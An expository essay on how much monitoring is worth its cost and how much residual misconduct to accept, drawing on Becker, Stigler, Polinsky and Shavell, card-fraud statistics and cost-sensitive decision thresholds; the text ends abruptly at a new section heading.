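# How closely to monitor when monitoring is costly, and how much unsafe behaviour to accept

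## What is being chosen when someone decides how closely to watch?

Monitoring is the effort one party makes to find out what another is doing and to keep it within bounds. Tax offices monitor taxpayers, employers monitor staff, banks monitor card payments, and companies that deploy AI systems monitor what those systems do. The overseer is the party that checks and may block or punish, and the agent is the person, firm or AI system being monitored. Most of what agents do is harmless, but the overseer usually cannot identify the harmful actions without spending money, time or attention.

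An overseer has to decide how much to check, how strong the evidence must be before acting on it, and what to do then. The first choice, called monitoring intensity, is the share of acts or agents the overseer checks, or the amount spent to raise the chance of detection. The evidence may be a missing receipt, a tip-off or a computer's risk score. The response may be to block the act, ask a question or punish. These choices affect each other. A bank can act on a weaker suspicion if it only phones the customer than if it cancels the card.

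### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, classifies ways of controlling behaviour according to whether the state intervenes before an act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, or only after harm has occurred.

A gate is a check made before an act takes effect. It can allow the act, block it or send it to a reviewer. Shavell's examples include a tollgate at a tunnel entrance that turns back vehicles carrying hazardous cargo, and a restaurant that may not open until it passes inspection. A fence around a reservoir is a similar but cruder barrier, since it keeps everyone out. These measures prevent harm by stopping the act itself, so they don't depend on whether the driver or would-be polluter fears punishment.

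Monitoring in the narrow sense happens while the agent acts, whereas an audit examines the record afterwards, too late to undo what it finds. When a city fines a hotel for running without sprinklers, last month's guests are no safer, but that owner and every owner who hears of the fine have a reason to install them. This is deterrence, meaning misconduct that agents avoid because they expect detection and a penalty. Audits also have some direct value. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, records that UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2.77 million compromised card numbers to the issuers in 2025, which allowed the issuers to protect those accounts. But audits have most of their effect through the expectations of people who have not yet been audited.

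A penalty deters an act only if its expected value at least matches the agent's benefit, whereas a gate can block the act without any penalty. Shavell imagines an act that brings the agent a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the benefit, so society would prefer that the act not happen. If the state penalises only actual harm, the penalty has to reach 500, because the agent faces it only one time in ten. An agent with assets of 300 cannot pay that much and goes ahead. If the state penalises the act itself every time, a penalty of about 50 is enough. Audits usually fall between these two cases because they examine only some acts. An auditor who examines one act in five, and always recognises a bad one, would need a penalty of 250 for the same effect.

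The case for a gate, which blocks unsafe acts in advance, is strongest where penalties are weak. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four considerations for choosing between rules in advance and liability afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Running costs can favour either approach. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than a ring of guards, but preventing bad driving would require a police officer beside every driver, which Shavell calls absurdly expensive, so societies fine bad drivers instead.

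Knowledge matters too, and gates are always at a disadvantage because whoever decides before an act knows less than whoever decides after it. If the police cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, their only gate is to ban everyone from carrying guns, which stops many people who would have done no harm. Even so, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, puts new emphasis on preventive controls in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025).

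A gate can work without deterring agents, but they still adapt to it. The EU requires "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, which means the payer must prove their identity in two independent ways. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), the rule remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, but fraud that works by manipulating the payer is growing. Criminals in Britain similarly persuade cardholders to hand over the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a purchase.

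### One day at the card desk

Card payments conveniently illustrate the remaining terms. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025), a statistics paper, uses a standard set of real payments for its tests. The set contains 284,807 payments made by European cardholders over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent (0.17 per cent, or about one in 580).

Now suppose that a bank screens those payments with a program that flags 90 per cent of the frauds and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the genuine payments. (Both percentages are invented for the illustration.)

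| | Fraudulent | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 443 | 2,843 |
| Let through | 49 | 281,472 |
| All payments | 492 | 284,315 |

The 49 frauds that the program fails to flag are misses, harmful acts that the check lets through. The 2,843 honest payments that it flags are false alarms, a term that covers any harmless act that the overseer flags, blocks or punishes. The program judges 99 per cent of honest customers correctly, yet roughly six in seven of its flags are false alarms. This happens because the base rate, the share of all acts that are harmful before any check, is very low. Even a small error rate on the harmless majority then produces far more false alarms than true detections.

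Strictly, 0.17 per cent understates the base rate, because banks already screened payments in 2013 and some thieves had presumably given up or gone elsewhere. The true base rate is the rate without any checks, and no one can observe that for long.

The residual rate is what remains under a given policy, but the term has two meanings. It can mean the share of acts that are harmful and get through, which in the example is 49 in 284,807, or 0.017 per cent. It can also mean the share of acts that are harmful, whether or not they are caught, which is still 0.17 per cent. A gate lowers the first rate directly, but the second falls only if fraudsters stop trying.

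British card fraud figures show the first kind of residual rate in money. UK Finance counted £594.9 million in losses across 3.78 million cases in 2025, and the industry stopped a further £1,333.3 million. About 69p of every pound of attempted card fraud therefore failed. The losses came to 5.7p in every £100 spent on cards.

Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing which payments they cover. The European Banking Authority puts fraud across the European Economic Area at around 0.002 per cent of the value of transactions in 2024. This is far lower than the British card figure, but it covers payments in general, including large bank transfers. The rate was steady from 2023 to 2024, while the total value of fraud rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion.

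False alarms are harder to count than frauds, because a bank that declines a payment may never learn that the customer was honest. Javelin Strategy's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, a consultancy report, estimated that false alarms affected about 1 in 15 American consumers in 2017. The figure is old, but it is large enough to suggest that most people's encounters with fraud control do not fall in the lower left of the table.

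### Three costs to add up

The overseer's problem is to keep down the sum of three costs:

- the checking itself, in money, staff and attention;
- the harmless activity that checks delay or block, or that people give up;
- the harm that still occurs.

More checking uses more resources and should reduce the amount of unsafe behaviour that gets through. Blocking actions on weaker evidence also reduces that amount, but it stops more safe actions. An overseer who looks at only one of these three quantities can always improve it by making the others worse.

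Amazon runs a fraud check that puts a price on all three. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a simplified version in which the program either passes an order or sends it to a human investigator. Passing an honest order earns the profit margin, while passing a fraudulent one loses most of the order's value. Every investigation has a cost, and investigating an honest customer adds a further cost for friction, such as an apology coupon or a drop in what that customer spends in later years. On a $500 pair of shoes with a 10 per cent margin, the seller gains $50 if the buyer is honest and loses $450 if the buyer is a thief. How suspicious an order must look before it is worth investigating depends on all of these amounts.

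Butler and colleagues warn against multiplying an order's price by its probability of fraud and investigating whenever the result is high. That rule would send almost every expensive order to an investigator, including orders from the customers a shop would least like to annoy. They also expect fraudsters to test the rule and cluster just below the threshold for investigation, so the program gives extra weight to recent cases near that threshold.

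The second cost is the easiest to overlook because customers don't report the purchases they abandon. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, an essay on the payments business, McKenzie points out that every extra box on a checkout form loses some honest buyers. A shop could cut fraud sharply by requiring a handshake with each customer, but it could then sell only to people who live nearby. Customers who stay may grow resentful. *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks in Credit Card Fraud* (2025) describes how repeated false alarms leave bank customers frustrated, insecure and more inclined to complain.

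Chilling is the loss that occurs when people give up harmless, useful acts for fear of being stopped or punished by mistake. Gates can cause it, but Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts also do, because their errors put even careful firms at risk and so discourage firms from entering a market or trying something new. They propose checking firms in advance against a regulator's safety standard, with compliance shielding a firm from some or all later liability, so that it knows what to expect. A gate can therefore reduce chilling if it replaces a more erratic punishment rather than adding to it.

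Money is an incomplete measure of the third cost. The average loss per case of British card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, but there were far more cases. UK Finance notes that each one causes the cardholder hassle, administration and distress, even though banks refund nearly all of them.

### Residual loss

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) is an early and influential statement that some loss remains under even the best arrangement. It examines the consequences of managers running firms with other people's money. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

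The costs of this arrangement, which they call agency costs, have three parts. The first is what the principal spends on monitoring, which they define broadly to include budgets, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The second is bonding, which is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to ensure the principal is compensated for bad conduct, as when a contractor posts a deposit against shoddy work. The third is the residual loss, the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

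In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling explain that they measure residual loss, the third item, on the assumption that both sides have already chosen the best levels of monitoring and bonding. Residual loss in this sense is what remains when further supervision would cost more than it saved, so it is not evidence of slack supervision. They therefore describe a manager's failure to maximise the firm's value as "perfectly consistent with efficiency".

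This defines a term and makes a claim about most agency relationships, but it does not prove that every relationship must leave some loss. The definition also covers less than the three-cost sum. The residual loss is the principal's loss, so it excludes harm to outsiders, and false alarms are not counted separately.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, extends the scheme from companies to AI systems that carry out long tasks for a user, such as one told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. The user knows less than the system about what it is doing and cannot spell out every limit beforehand, which is the same problem that arises in companies. Kolt thinks monitoring, incentives and enforcement may all work less well on systems that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can understand. A penalty, for instance, deters an agent only if the agent takes it into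 account.

### What "efficient" means here

In this literature, calling a policy "efficient" means only that it has the lowest total cost. Shavell uses a slightly broader criterion, social welfare, which is the benefit people get from their acts minus the harm and the cost of enforcement. Taken literally, this counts a wrongdoer's gains as a benefit, and Shavell acknowledges that the criterion leaves things out.

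Some people may reject the standard. Someone who thinks a victim has a right not to be robbed will not accept a robbery just because a guard would have cost more. Someone else may accept the total harm and expense in principle but object to who bears it, for example if false alarms mostly affect one group of customers, or if missed cases mostly affect people who cannot absorb a loss.

How much fraud is worth accepting also depends on whose costs are counted. McKenzie accepts that merchants should put up with some fraud, but sees a need for regulation where firms can spend "other people's risk budgets", as with identity theft. UK Finance, which has an interest in the matter, makes a similar complaint about technology companies. It reports that 66 per cent of authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, begins online, while banks are the only firms with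 a duty to reimburse. A platform that bears none of those losses can minimise its own costs and still leave far more fraud than would be cheapest for everyone together.

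## Why can the least costly rate of misconduct be above zero?

The question of how much misconduct to leave in place came up in the economics of crime before Jensen and Meckling named residual loss. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asks how much money and punishment a state should use to enforce its laws. He then puts the same question "more strangely": how many offences should the state permit, and how many offenders should go unpunished?

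Becker's method is to add up what crime costs a society and look for the lowest total. If O is the number of offences, the total loss is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

D is net damage, the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with the number of offences, O, and with p, the probability that an offence ends in conviction. The punishment, f, is measured as the sum of money whose loss would hurt the offender equally, so p × f × O is the total punishment offenders suffer. b converts that suffering into a cost to society. It is about zero for fines, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. It is above one for prison, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

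A state that cared only about deterrence could raise p, the probability of conviction, close to 1 and set f, the punishment, above anything a criminal might gain. It could then reduce offences to almost any level it chose, but the already substantial costs of catching and punishing people would rise. Becker reports that police and courts in the United States spent about $500 per reported offence on seven major felonies in 1965.

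The formula also implies that the least costly number of offences would be zero if catching and punishing offenders cost nothing and every offence harmed others more than it benefited the offender. An offence is therefore worth leaving alone only if the offender gains more than others lose, or if preventing it would cost more than the offence itself.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, which dates from 1970, Stigler (1974) describes the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society "believes it can afford". Enough police could identify almost every speeding car. Stigler infers from the hunt for Britain's great train robbers that few sane criminals would escape a state that spared no expense. No state spends without limit on ordinary crimes, and Stigler thinks an enforcement agency should minimise the sum of the damage from offences and its own costs.

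An agency that followed this rule would stop spending once another dollar prevented less than a dollar of damage. Stigler's example is the US Secret Service, which reported that counterfeit money cost the public $1,658,100.75 in fiscal year 1967. The agency spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on counterfeiting, or about five times the loss. That doesn't prove it overspent, since counterfeiters would presumably have passed far more money if nobody had been looking for them. The rule depends on whether one more dollar of enforcement would have reduced the loss by a dollar, which can't be worked out from annual totals.

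### Why the expected fine falls short of the harm

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the rule an exact form. In their basic model each person has one opportunity to commit a harmful act, and the symbols are as follows:

- g is what a person gains from the act. It varies from person to person, with density z(g), and Z(g) is the share of people whose gain is no more than g.
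- h is the harm that one act does.
- e is what the state spends on enforcement, and p(e) is the probability of detection that this spending buys. More spending raises p, but by less and less.
- w is a person's wealth, which is also the largest fine the state can collect.

Suppose for now that the state always sets the largest fine. A person commits the act if the gain exceeds the expected fine, p(e)w. Social welfare, again gains minus harm and enforcement costs, is:

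W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − e, where the integral runs from p(e)w upwards.

Now let the state spend slightly more. The expected fine goes up a little, which deters the people whose gain was only just above it. Each extra unit of spending deters dZ(p(e)w)/de of them, as a share of the population. Each of them would have gained p(e)w and done harm h, so deterring one raises welfare by h − p(e)w. The state should keep spending until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which is 1:

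[h − p(e)w] × [dZ(p(e)w)/de] = 1

The right-hand side is positive, and so is the number of people whom extra spending deters. The first bracket must then be positive too, so the expected fine is below the harm.

Suppose the expected fine exactly equals the harm. People on the borderline then gain as much from the act as others lose, so society loses almost nothing if a few of them go ahead. Lowering the probability of detection saves money, so the state should lower it. As the probability falls, the harm from the additional acts exceeds the gain by more and more, until the extra damage from a further cut cancels the saving. Polinsky and Shavell call the result underdeterrence. Some people still commit acts that do more harm than good, because preventing those acts would cost more than the net harm they cause.

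The condition can be rearranged to show that the expected fine should equal the harm minus the cost of deterring one more act. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, offers a more general rule of this type. Two familiar maxims are special cases of it, that punishment should equal the damage and that it should be enough to deter. Under this rule, the right punishment can be lower or higher than the damage.

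The best expected fine can exceed the harm done because an offence may itself create enforcement costs. Suppose an act does $100 of harm, the state catches one offender in ten, and collecting each fine costs $50. Polinsky and Shavell's formula gives a fine of $1,050, which is the harm divided by the probability of detection, plus the collection cost. The expected fine is then $105, which covers the $100 of harm and the $5 expected cost of collection. The cost of searching for offenders is therefore a reason to accept more misconduct, but the cost of dealing with each one caught is a reason to deter more of it.

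### When zero is best

To illustrate the condition, suppose that gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest possible penalty is 1, and a detection probability of p costs c times p. The expected penalty is then p, and the share of people who offend is 1 − p. This residual rate counts every harmful act, caught or uncaught. Deterring one more act always costs c, so if each act does harm h, the best detection probability is h − c, up to a maximum of 1.

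With c = 0.2 the results are:

| Harm per act (h) | Best detection probability (p) | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 1.2 or more | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, certain detection would cost 0.20 and leave no offences. Detection with a probability of 0.8 costs 0.16 and leaves one person in five offending. These offenders gain 0.9 on average and do harm of 1 each, so the net damage averaged over the whole population is 0.02. The total cost is 0.18, which is less than the 0.20 needed to eliminate the offence.

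When the harm is 1.2, even the person with the most to gain does net damage of 0.2, which equals the cost of deterring them. The right rate of misconduct is therefore zero, even though the expected penalty of 1 is less than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell's result concerns the size of the expected fine and does not guarantee that any misconduct will remain.

### When zero is never best

In that example, going from 98 to 99 per cent detection costs no more than going from 1 to 2 per cent. Detection usually gets harder as it nears 100 per cent, because overseers find the easy cases first. Suppose instead that detecting a share p of offences costs kp/(1 − p), where k sets the general level of costs. If k is 0.01, detecting half of all offences costs 0.01, detecting 90 per cent costs 0.09, and detecting 99 per cent costs 0.99, while no budget is large enough to detect them all.

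This time, leave the offenders' gains out of the sum entirely, so that the aim is to minimise harm plus spending. Gains and penalties otherwise stay as before. If r is the residual rate, 1 − p, the total cost is

hr + k(1 − r)/r

Letting r rise by a very small amount adds h times that amount in harm and saves k/r² times that amount in spending. The two are equal when r is the square root of k/h, provided that h is larger than k. With k = 0.01:

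| Harm per act (h) | Best residual rate (r) | Expected harm (hr) | Spending on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 9.99 |

Each time the harm per act becomes 100 times larger, the best rate of misconduct falls tenfold, but expected harm (the rate multiplied by the harm per act) rises tenfold. An overseer who reported only the rate would therefore seem to be improving while expected harm grew.

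The two examples differ in how much the overseer must spend to prevent the last few offences. If that amount stays below the damage those offences would do, the overseer should prevent them all. If it rises without limit, some offences will always remain, however harmful they are and however little weight the offenders' gains are given. Which case applies is a factual question about the particular kind of checking, so it can't be settled by theory alone.

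### Heavy penalties and rare checks

The argument so far assumed the largest possible fine, because deterrence in the basic model depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with double parking. If an expected fine of $10 is enough, the state could fine drivers $100 and catch one in ten. If drivers have $10,000 each, it could instead fine them the full amount and catch one in a thousand. Drivers who care only about the average fine would behave the same under both policies, and the state could do without most of its traffic wardens under the second. Becker had already concluded that the probability of detection could be close to zero if the fine were high enough.

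Enforcement often looks a little like this. Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures showing that only 13.8 per cent of burglaries led to an arrest, and that 1.7 per cent of individual tax returns were audited in 1995. But the fines are far below the maximum. The usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20 per cent of the unpaid amount. For drunk driving, they cite an estimate that the expected fine was $12.82 while the expected harm was $47.77, in 1986 dollars.

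They conclude that many fines could rise and that society probably deters too little in many areas. Some misconduct may be worth accepting, but that doesn't mean the current amount is right.

Still, few people want ruinous fines for minor offences such as double parking, and economists have found several reasons to avoid them. The most obvious is that nobody can pay more than they own, which matters most when the harm is huge. Another is risk aversion, the preference for a certain loss over a gamble with the same average loss.

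Suppose a driver has $10,000 and gets satisfaction from money in proportion to its logarithm, so that each dollar matters more as fewer remain. A 1 in 10 chance of a $100 fine deters this driver as much as a chance of about 1 in 2,300 of a $9,000 fine. But the average payment is $10 with the smaller fine and about $3.90 with the larger one. The offender is equally badly off either way, while the state collects about $6 less per offender and has to raise the difference in taxes. The larger fine is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than $6 per offender in enforcement costs.

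Some offenders may enjoy risk, and Becker points out that rare, severe punishments deter them less than frequent, mild ones that are equal on average. Judges have long held that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and Becker's model can explain this if offenders on balance prefer risk.

Penalties also have to provide marginal deterrence, which means giving people who will offend anyway a reason to choose the less harmful act. Stigler observes that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. If a kidnapper already faces the maximum sentence, the law offers no further reason to spare the victim. Penalties therefore have to increase with harm, so most must be below the maximum.

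The need to deter worse acts can make it worth tolerating minor misconduct, even when it is easy to detect. Polinsky and Shavell compare two acts, one worse than the other, and suppose that the expected fine for the lesser act equals its harm. Lowering that fine slightly leads some people who would otherwise have done nothing to commit the lesser act, but their gain is about equal to the harm they cause. It also leads some people to commit the lesser act instead of the worse one, which is an improvement because the worse act was underdeterred. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) model people who choose how harmful to be and a state that monitors all levels of harm at the same rate. They find that some range of very minor acts should be legal.

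Several practical considerations point the same way:

- Juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too severe, and offenders facing ruin will spend more on avoiding detection.
- One patrol often detects many kinds of offence. An officer who is at the roadside to catch drivers running red lights will also see people littering, so the state gains little by combining rare checks on litter with enormous fines.
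- Courts make mistakes. Innocent people usually far outnumber guilty ones, and a maximum fine exposes all of them to a small risk of ruin.
- Many people would consider even $100 unfair for double parking. If fairness caps the fine there, the state needs a one-in-ten chance of detection to produce an expected fine of $10.

Because the fairness cap keeps the fine small, each extra check deters less. Polinsky and Shavell note that the best probability of checking could therefore fall rather than rise, leaving more people double parking.

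### Fraud as a business expense

The best-known popular version of the argument is McKenzie's essay on payment fraud. In a later commentary, *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie dates the essay to September 2022 and traces its title to Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*. Davies describes fraud as an "equilibrium quantity". An economy has to check some things but can't check everything, so how much it chooses to check determines how much fraud it has.

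The essay describes an imaginary director of fraud who has to propose a target to the chief executive. McKenzie thinks a target of zero fraud would be as silly as a marketing director's plan to spend nothing on marketing, because beyond some point stricter checks lose more in honest sales than they save in stolen goods. Many shops, for example, let customers buy without opening an account. The shops know less about these customers and suffer more fraud, but they make extra sales.

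How much fraud a business should accept depends heavily on its profit margin. Suppose a company sells a $100 item that costs it $10 to supply. Ignoring bank fees, it makes $90 from an honest buyer and loses $10 to a thief. It can therefore expect to profit from any order with less than a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If the item costs $90 to supply, the break-even point falls to 10 per cent. McKenzie expects sellers of software, games and streaming to tolerate far more fraud than sellers of Apple hardware or games consoles, who may hold a first-time order until they have spoken to the buyer.

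McKenzie's argument resembles Becker's, except that McKenzie's shop mainly avoids chilling (the loss of honest business), while Becker's state saves on police and courts. The shop also ignores the fraudster's gain when making its decision, so one can accept the conclusion without counting that gain as a benefit to society.

McKenzie extends the argument to benefits fraud and tax evasion, and says that society should accept some of both. The same reasoning applies, but public bodies have different incentives from businesses. A shop that checks too strictly loses sales, whereas a benefits office that checks too strictly may spend less because eligible people give up on their claims, and this could look like success. Public bodies therefore can't rely on their own accounts to judge when their checks are too strict.

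### Is misconduct ever "optimal"?

One objection to the wording is that nobody wants fraud. A shop or a state chooses an amount of prevention, and the fraud that remains is an unwelcome by-product. McKenzie's comparison of fraud with marketing and rent is loose, because a business gets something for its rent but nothing for its stolen goods. It benefits only from what it saves by making fewer checks.

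This is right about payment fraud and most crimes, so the best residual rate is not a quota to be met. In the second example above, an invention that cut k to a quarter of its previous level would halve the best rate of misconduct, and an overseer who still accepted the old rate would be leaving too much harm in place. If fraud fell for some unrelated reason, there would be no case for letting it rise again.

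In some exceptional cases, though, it is better that the act is done. Polinsky and Shavell mention someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. If that person is starving and the owner loses only a few tins, even an overseer who could enforce the rule perfectly at no cost should want them to take the food. Becker makes a similar point about competition law. If some restraints of trade raised economic welfare, a fine equal to the harm each restraint causes would let those continue and stop the rest.

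### Whose gains count?

These exceptions depend on counting the offender's gain. Stigler objects to this, asking what evidence there is that society places any positive value on what a murderer, a rapist or an arsonist gains from the crime. The examples Stigler can think of are minor, such as a thief who then needs less welfare, or an arsonist whose fire warms the neighbours' houses.

Polinsky and Shavell reply that leaving such gains out would not overturn the analysis. Society would want more deterrence, possibly complete, and so would tend to want higher penalties and more detection. In the first worked example, with harm of 1 and c = 0.2, the best residual rate is 20 per cent if gains count in full, but zero if each unit of gain counts for 0.8 or less. The second example still left some misconduct in place, even though it ignored gains.

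The dispute is therefore decisive when offenders gain nearly as much as they take from others and the last offences cost little to prevent, but almost irrelevant when those offences are extremely expensive to find.

Theft is hard to fit into this calculation because it moves wealth from one person to another, so if the thief's gain counts in full, there seems to be no net harm. Becker answers that thieves spend time and equipment and risk prison to get what they take. If stealing is a competitive trade, the time, equipment and risk are together worth roughly as much as the loot, so the victim's loss is a reasonable first estimate of the cost to society. Many people will still feel that this misses what is wrong with theft.

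Most people would probably count some of offenders' gains and not others. They might count the time a driver saves by speeding to a hospital, but not the pleasure of an assault. According to *Counting offenders' gains?* (2022), the earlier debate took the content of the law as given, whereas the prior question is which acts should be crimes at all. Much of the argument about gains seems to fit better under that question. If a legislature has banned an act because it considers the gains worthless, an enforcement agency that counts those gains is quietly reversing the decision.

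Stigler suggests that the public sometimes does not want a law enforced, as with ordinary drinking or moderate speeding. Cutting the agency's budget is easier than changing the statute, so a legislature may do that instead, and the agency then pursues only chronic drunks and very fast drivers. The cost of policing therefore does not explain all the remaining offences, since voters do not greatly mind some of them.

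### What victims are owed

That still leaves the objection that a victim's right not to be robbed doesn't depend on the price of a guard.

Becker largely sets aside the complaint about rights. He acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about which acts violate basic rights, and he assumes agreement about damages and benefits before the analysis begins. He answers the claim that no money could compensate for murder or rape by saying that fines alone are inadequate whenever the harm exceeds what the offender can pay, and that prison must then supplement them. This deals with the form of punishment but not with the complaint about rights. Polinsky and Shavell come closer by including people's satisfaction at seeing fair punishments, but a right is supposed to protect people even when others take no satisfaction in respecting it.

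A stronger reply is that a right not to be robbed, which the thief violates, differs from a right to unlimited protection against robbery. Unlimited protection would impose taxes, searches and surveillance on everybody else, and they have rights too. Even a state that regards robbery as absolutely wrong has to stop spending on protection at some point.

Refusing to put a value on the harm doesn't avoid the problem either, because the monitoring budget implies one. In the second example, an overseer who stops at a residual rate of 1 per cent when k is 0.01 is acting as if each offence did harm of 100. An overseer who regarded the harm as infinite would always have reason to spend more.

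Rights can still change what the overseer should do. They can rule out counting the robber's gain as a benefit, and they can set a minimum level of protection for each person, so that the overseer can't lower total costs by abandoning a neighbourhood that is expensive to police. Even if the overseer was right not to post another guard, the victim of a robbery still has a right to demand an investigation, the return of the property and compensation.

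## Where should the line be drawn when harmless acts are stopped too?

An overseer can reduce misconduct without paying for more checks by acting on weaker evidence, but this also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. How much evidence the overseer should require depends partly on whether people change their behaviour in response. The simplest case to start with is one in which they don't, so the overseer sees the same mix of acts every day whatever it does.

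### Odds and costs

Suppose that a check leaves the overseer believing that an act is harmful with probability q. A false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Blocking the act costs (1 − q)F on average, because it is a mistake only if the act is harmless. Letting it through costs qM on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

q / (1 − q) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the act is harmful, and the right side is the cost of a false alarm (F) divided by the cost of a miss (M). For McKenzie's 90 per cent break-even point for a cheaply supplied $100 item, F is $90 and M is $10, so the odds are nine to one.

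In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett give the same rule for any program that sorts cases into two groups. *The threshold model revisited* describes a medical version, Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating are equally good on average.

A probability of 50 per cent has no special importance here. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while refusing a thief is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest payment earns 2 per cent, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. These figures give the following thresholds:

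| Payment | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20.20 | $30 | 40% |
| $100 | $22 | $120 | 15% |
| $1,000 | $40 | $1,020 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | $220 | $10,020 | 2.1% |

Each cost in the table is how much worse off the bank is after the wrong decision than after the right one. The false alarm on a $100 payment costs $22 because the bank loses $20 by annoying the customer and also gives up its $2.

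It is easy to miscount costs and benefits when adding up totals. Elkan criticises a widely used set of German loan data that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to correct decisions. If the bank lends to four good customers, it gains 1 on each, or 4 in total. If it lends to one good customer and one defaulter, and refuses one of each, it loses 4. The true difference is 8, but the data set's costs differ by only 6 because they leave out the profit on good loans. The threshold for approving each loan is the same either way, but an overseer who used such costs to compare whole policies, or to decide whether a check is worth its running costs, would be misled.

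### How strong must the evidence be?

The probability q combines how common harmful acts are with what the check has found. Bayes' rule separates them. It multiplies the odds before the check by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful acts produce this evidence than harmless acts do. The overseer should block when

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (number of harmless acts / number of harmful acts)

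If there are 999 harmless acts for every harmful one, and missing a harmful act is 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, then stopping an act is justified only when the evidence is at least about ten times as likely to appear with a harmful act as with a harmless one.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same rule on a graph. It plots the share of harmful acts caught, on the vertical axis, against the share of harmless acts blocked, on the horizontal axis. Both shares rise as the overseer accepts weaker evidence. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of the borderline acts. The curve is steep at first, while the evidence is strong, and then flattens. The overseer should keep lowering the standard of evidence until the slope falls to the value on the right-hand side of the rule.

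In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the overseer should stop where the slope of the ROC curve is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad, the overseer should continue along the curve until the slope falls to one fifth, which means blocking far more harmless cases.

### 100,000 acts a day

Suppose that agents carry out 100,000 acts a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that the overseer can choose between two standards of evidence. (All the figures are invented.)

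| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts caught | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful acts missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
| False alarms per catch, on average | 11 | 101 |

The looser standard catches nine more harmful acts and adds 8,991 false alarms, or 999 for each extra catch. Loosening is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The average in the bottom row, 101 false alarms per catch, is misleading here. An overseer who thought a miss was 200 times as bad as a false alarm might accept the looser standard because 101 is less than 200, even though each of the nine extra catches adds 999 false alarms.

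One in 1,000 of these 9,000 additional acts is harmful, the same rate as among acts picked at random. So if stopping them is worthwhile, an overseer with no way to check acts would do better to ban the activity than to allow it. Few everyday harms are bad enough to justify such a ban, although a catastrophic one might be.

The strict standard is better than letting everything through if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Yet it makes 1,009 mistakes a day, whereas letting everything through makes 100 and is 99.9 per cent accurate. Provost and Fawcett use the same 999-to-1 ratio to show why accuracy is a poor measure when harmful cases are rare.

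### A fixed budget for false alarms

Many overseers can't say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but do know how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can use the Neyman-Pearson rule, which is to catch as many harmful acts as possible without exceeding that limit. To do this, they rank acts by likelihood ratio and block them from the highest ratio down until they reach the limit. An overseer who can tolerate stopping 1 per cent of harmless acts would choose the strict standard in the example.

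Like a monitoring budget, a limit on false alarms implies a judgement about how bad misses are. An overseer who won't accept 300 more false alarms to catch one more unsafe act is treating a miss as at most 300 times as bad as a false alarm.

The budget also doesn't adjust when harmful acts become rarer. If they fell from 100 a day to 10, the strict standard would catch nine of them with about 1,000 false alarms, or 111 per catch instead of 11. The cost-ratio rule would then require stronger evidence, while a 1 per cent limit would leave the standard unchanged.

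One program may catch the most at a limit of 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. Provost and Fawcett therefore warn that an overseer who buys or builds a single "best" program may regret it when the limit changes.

### Allow, ask or block

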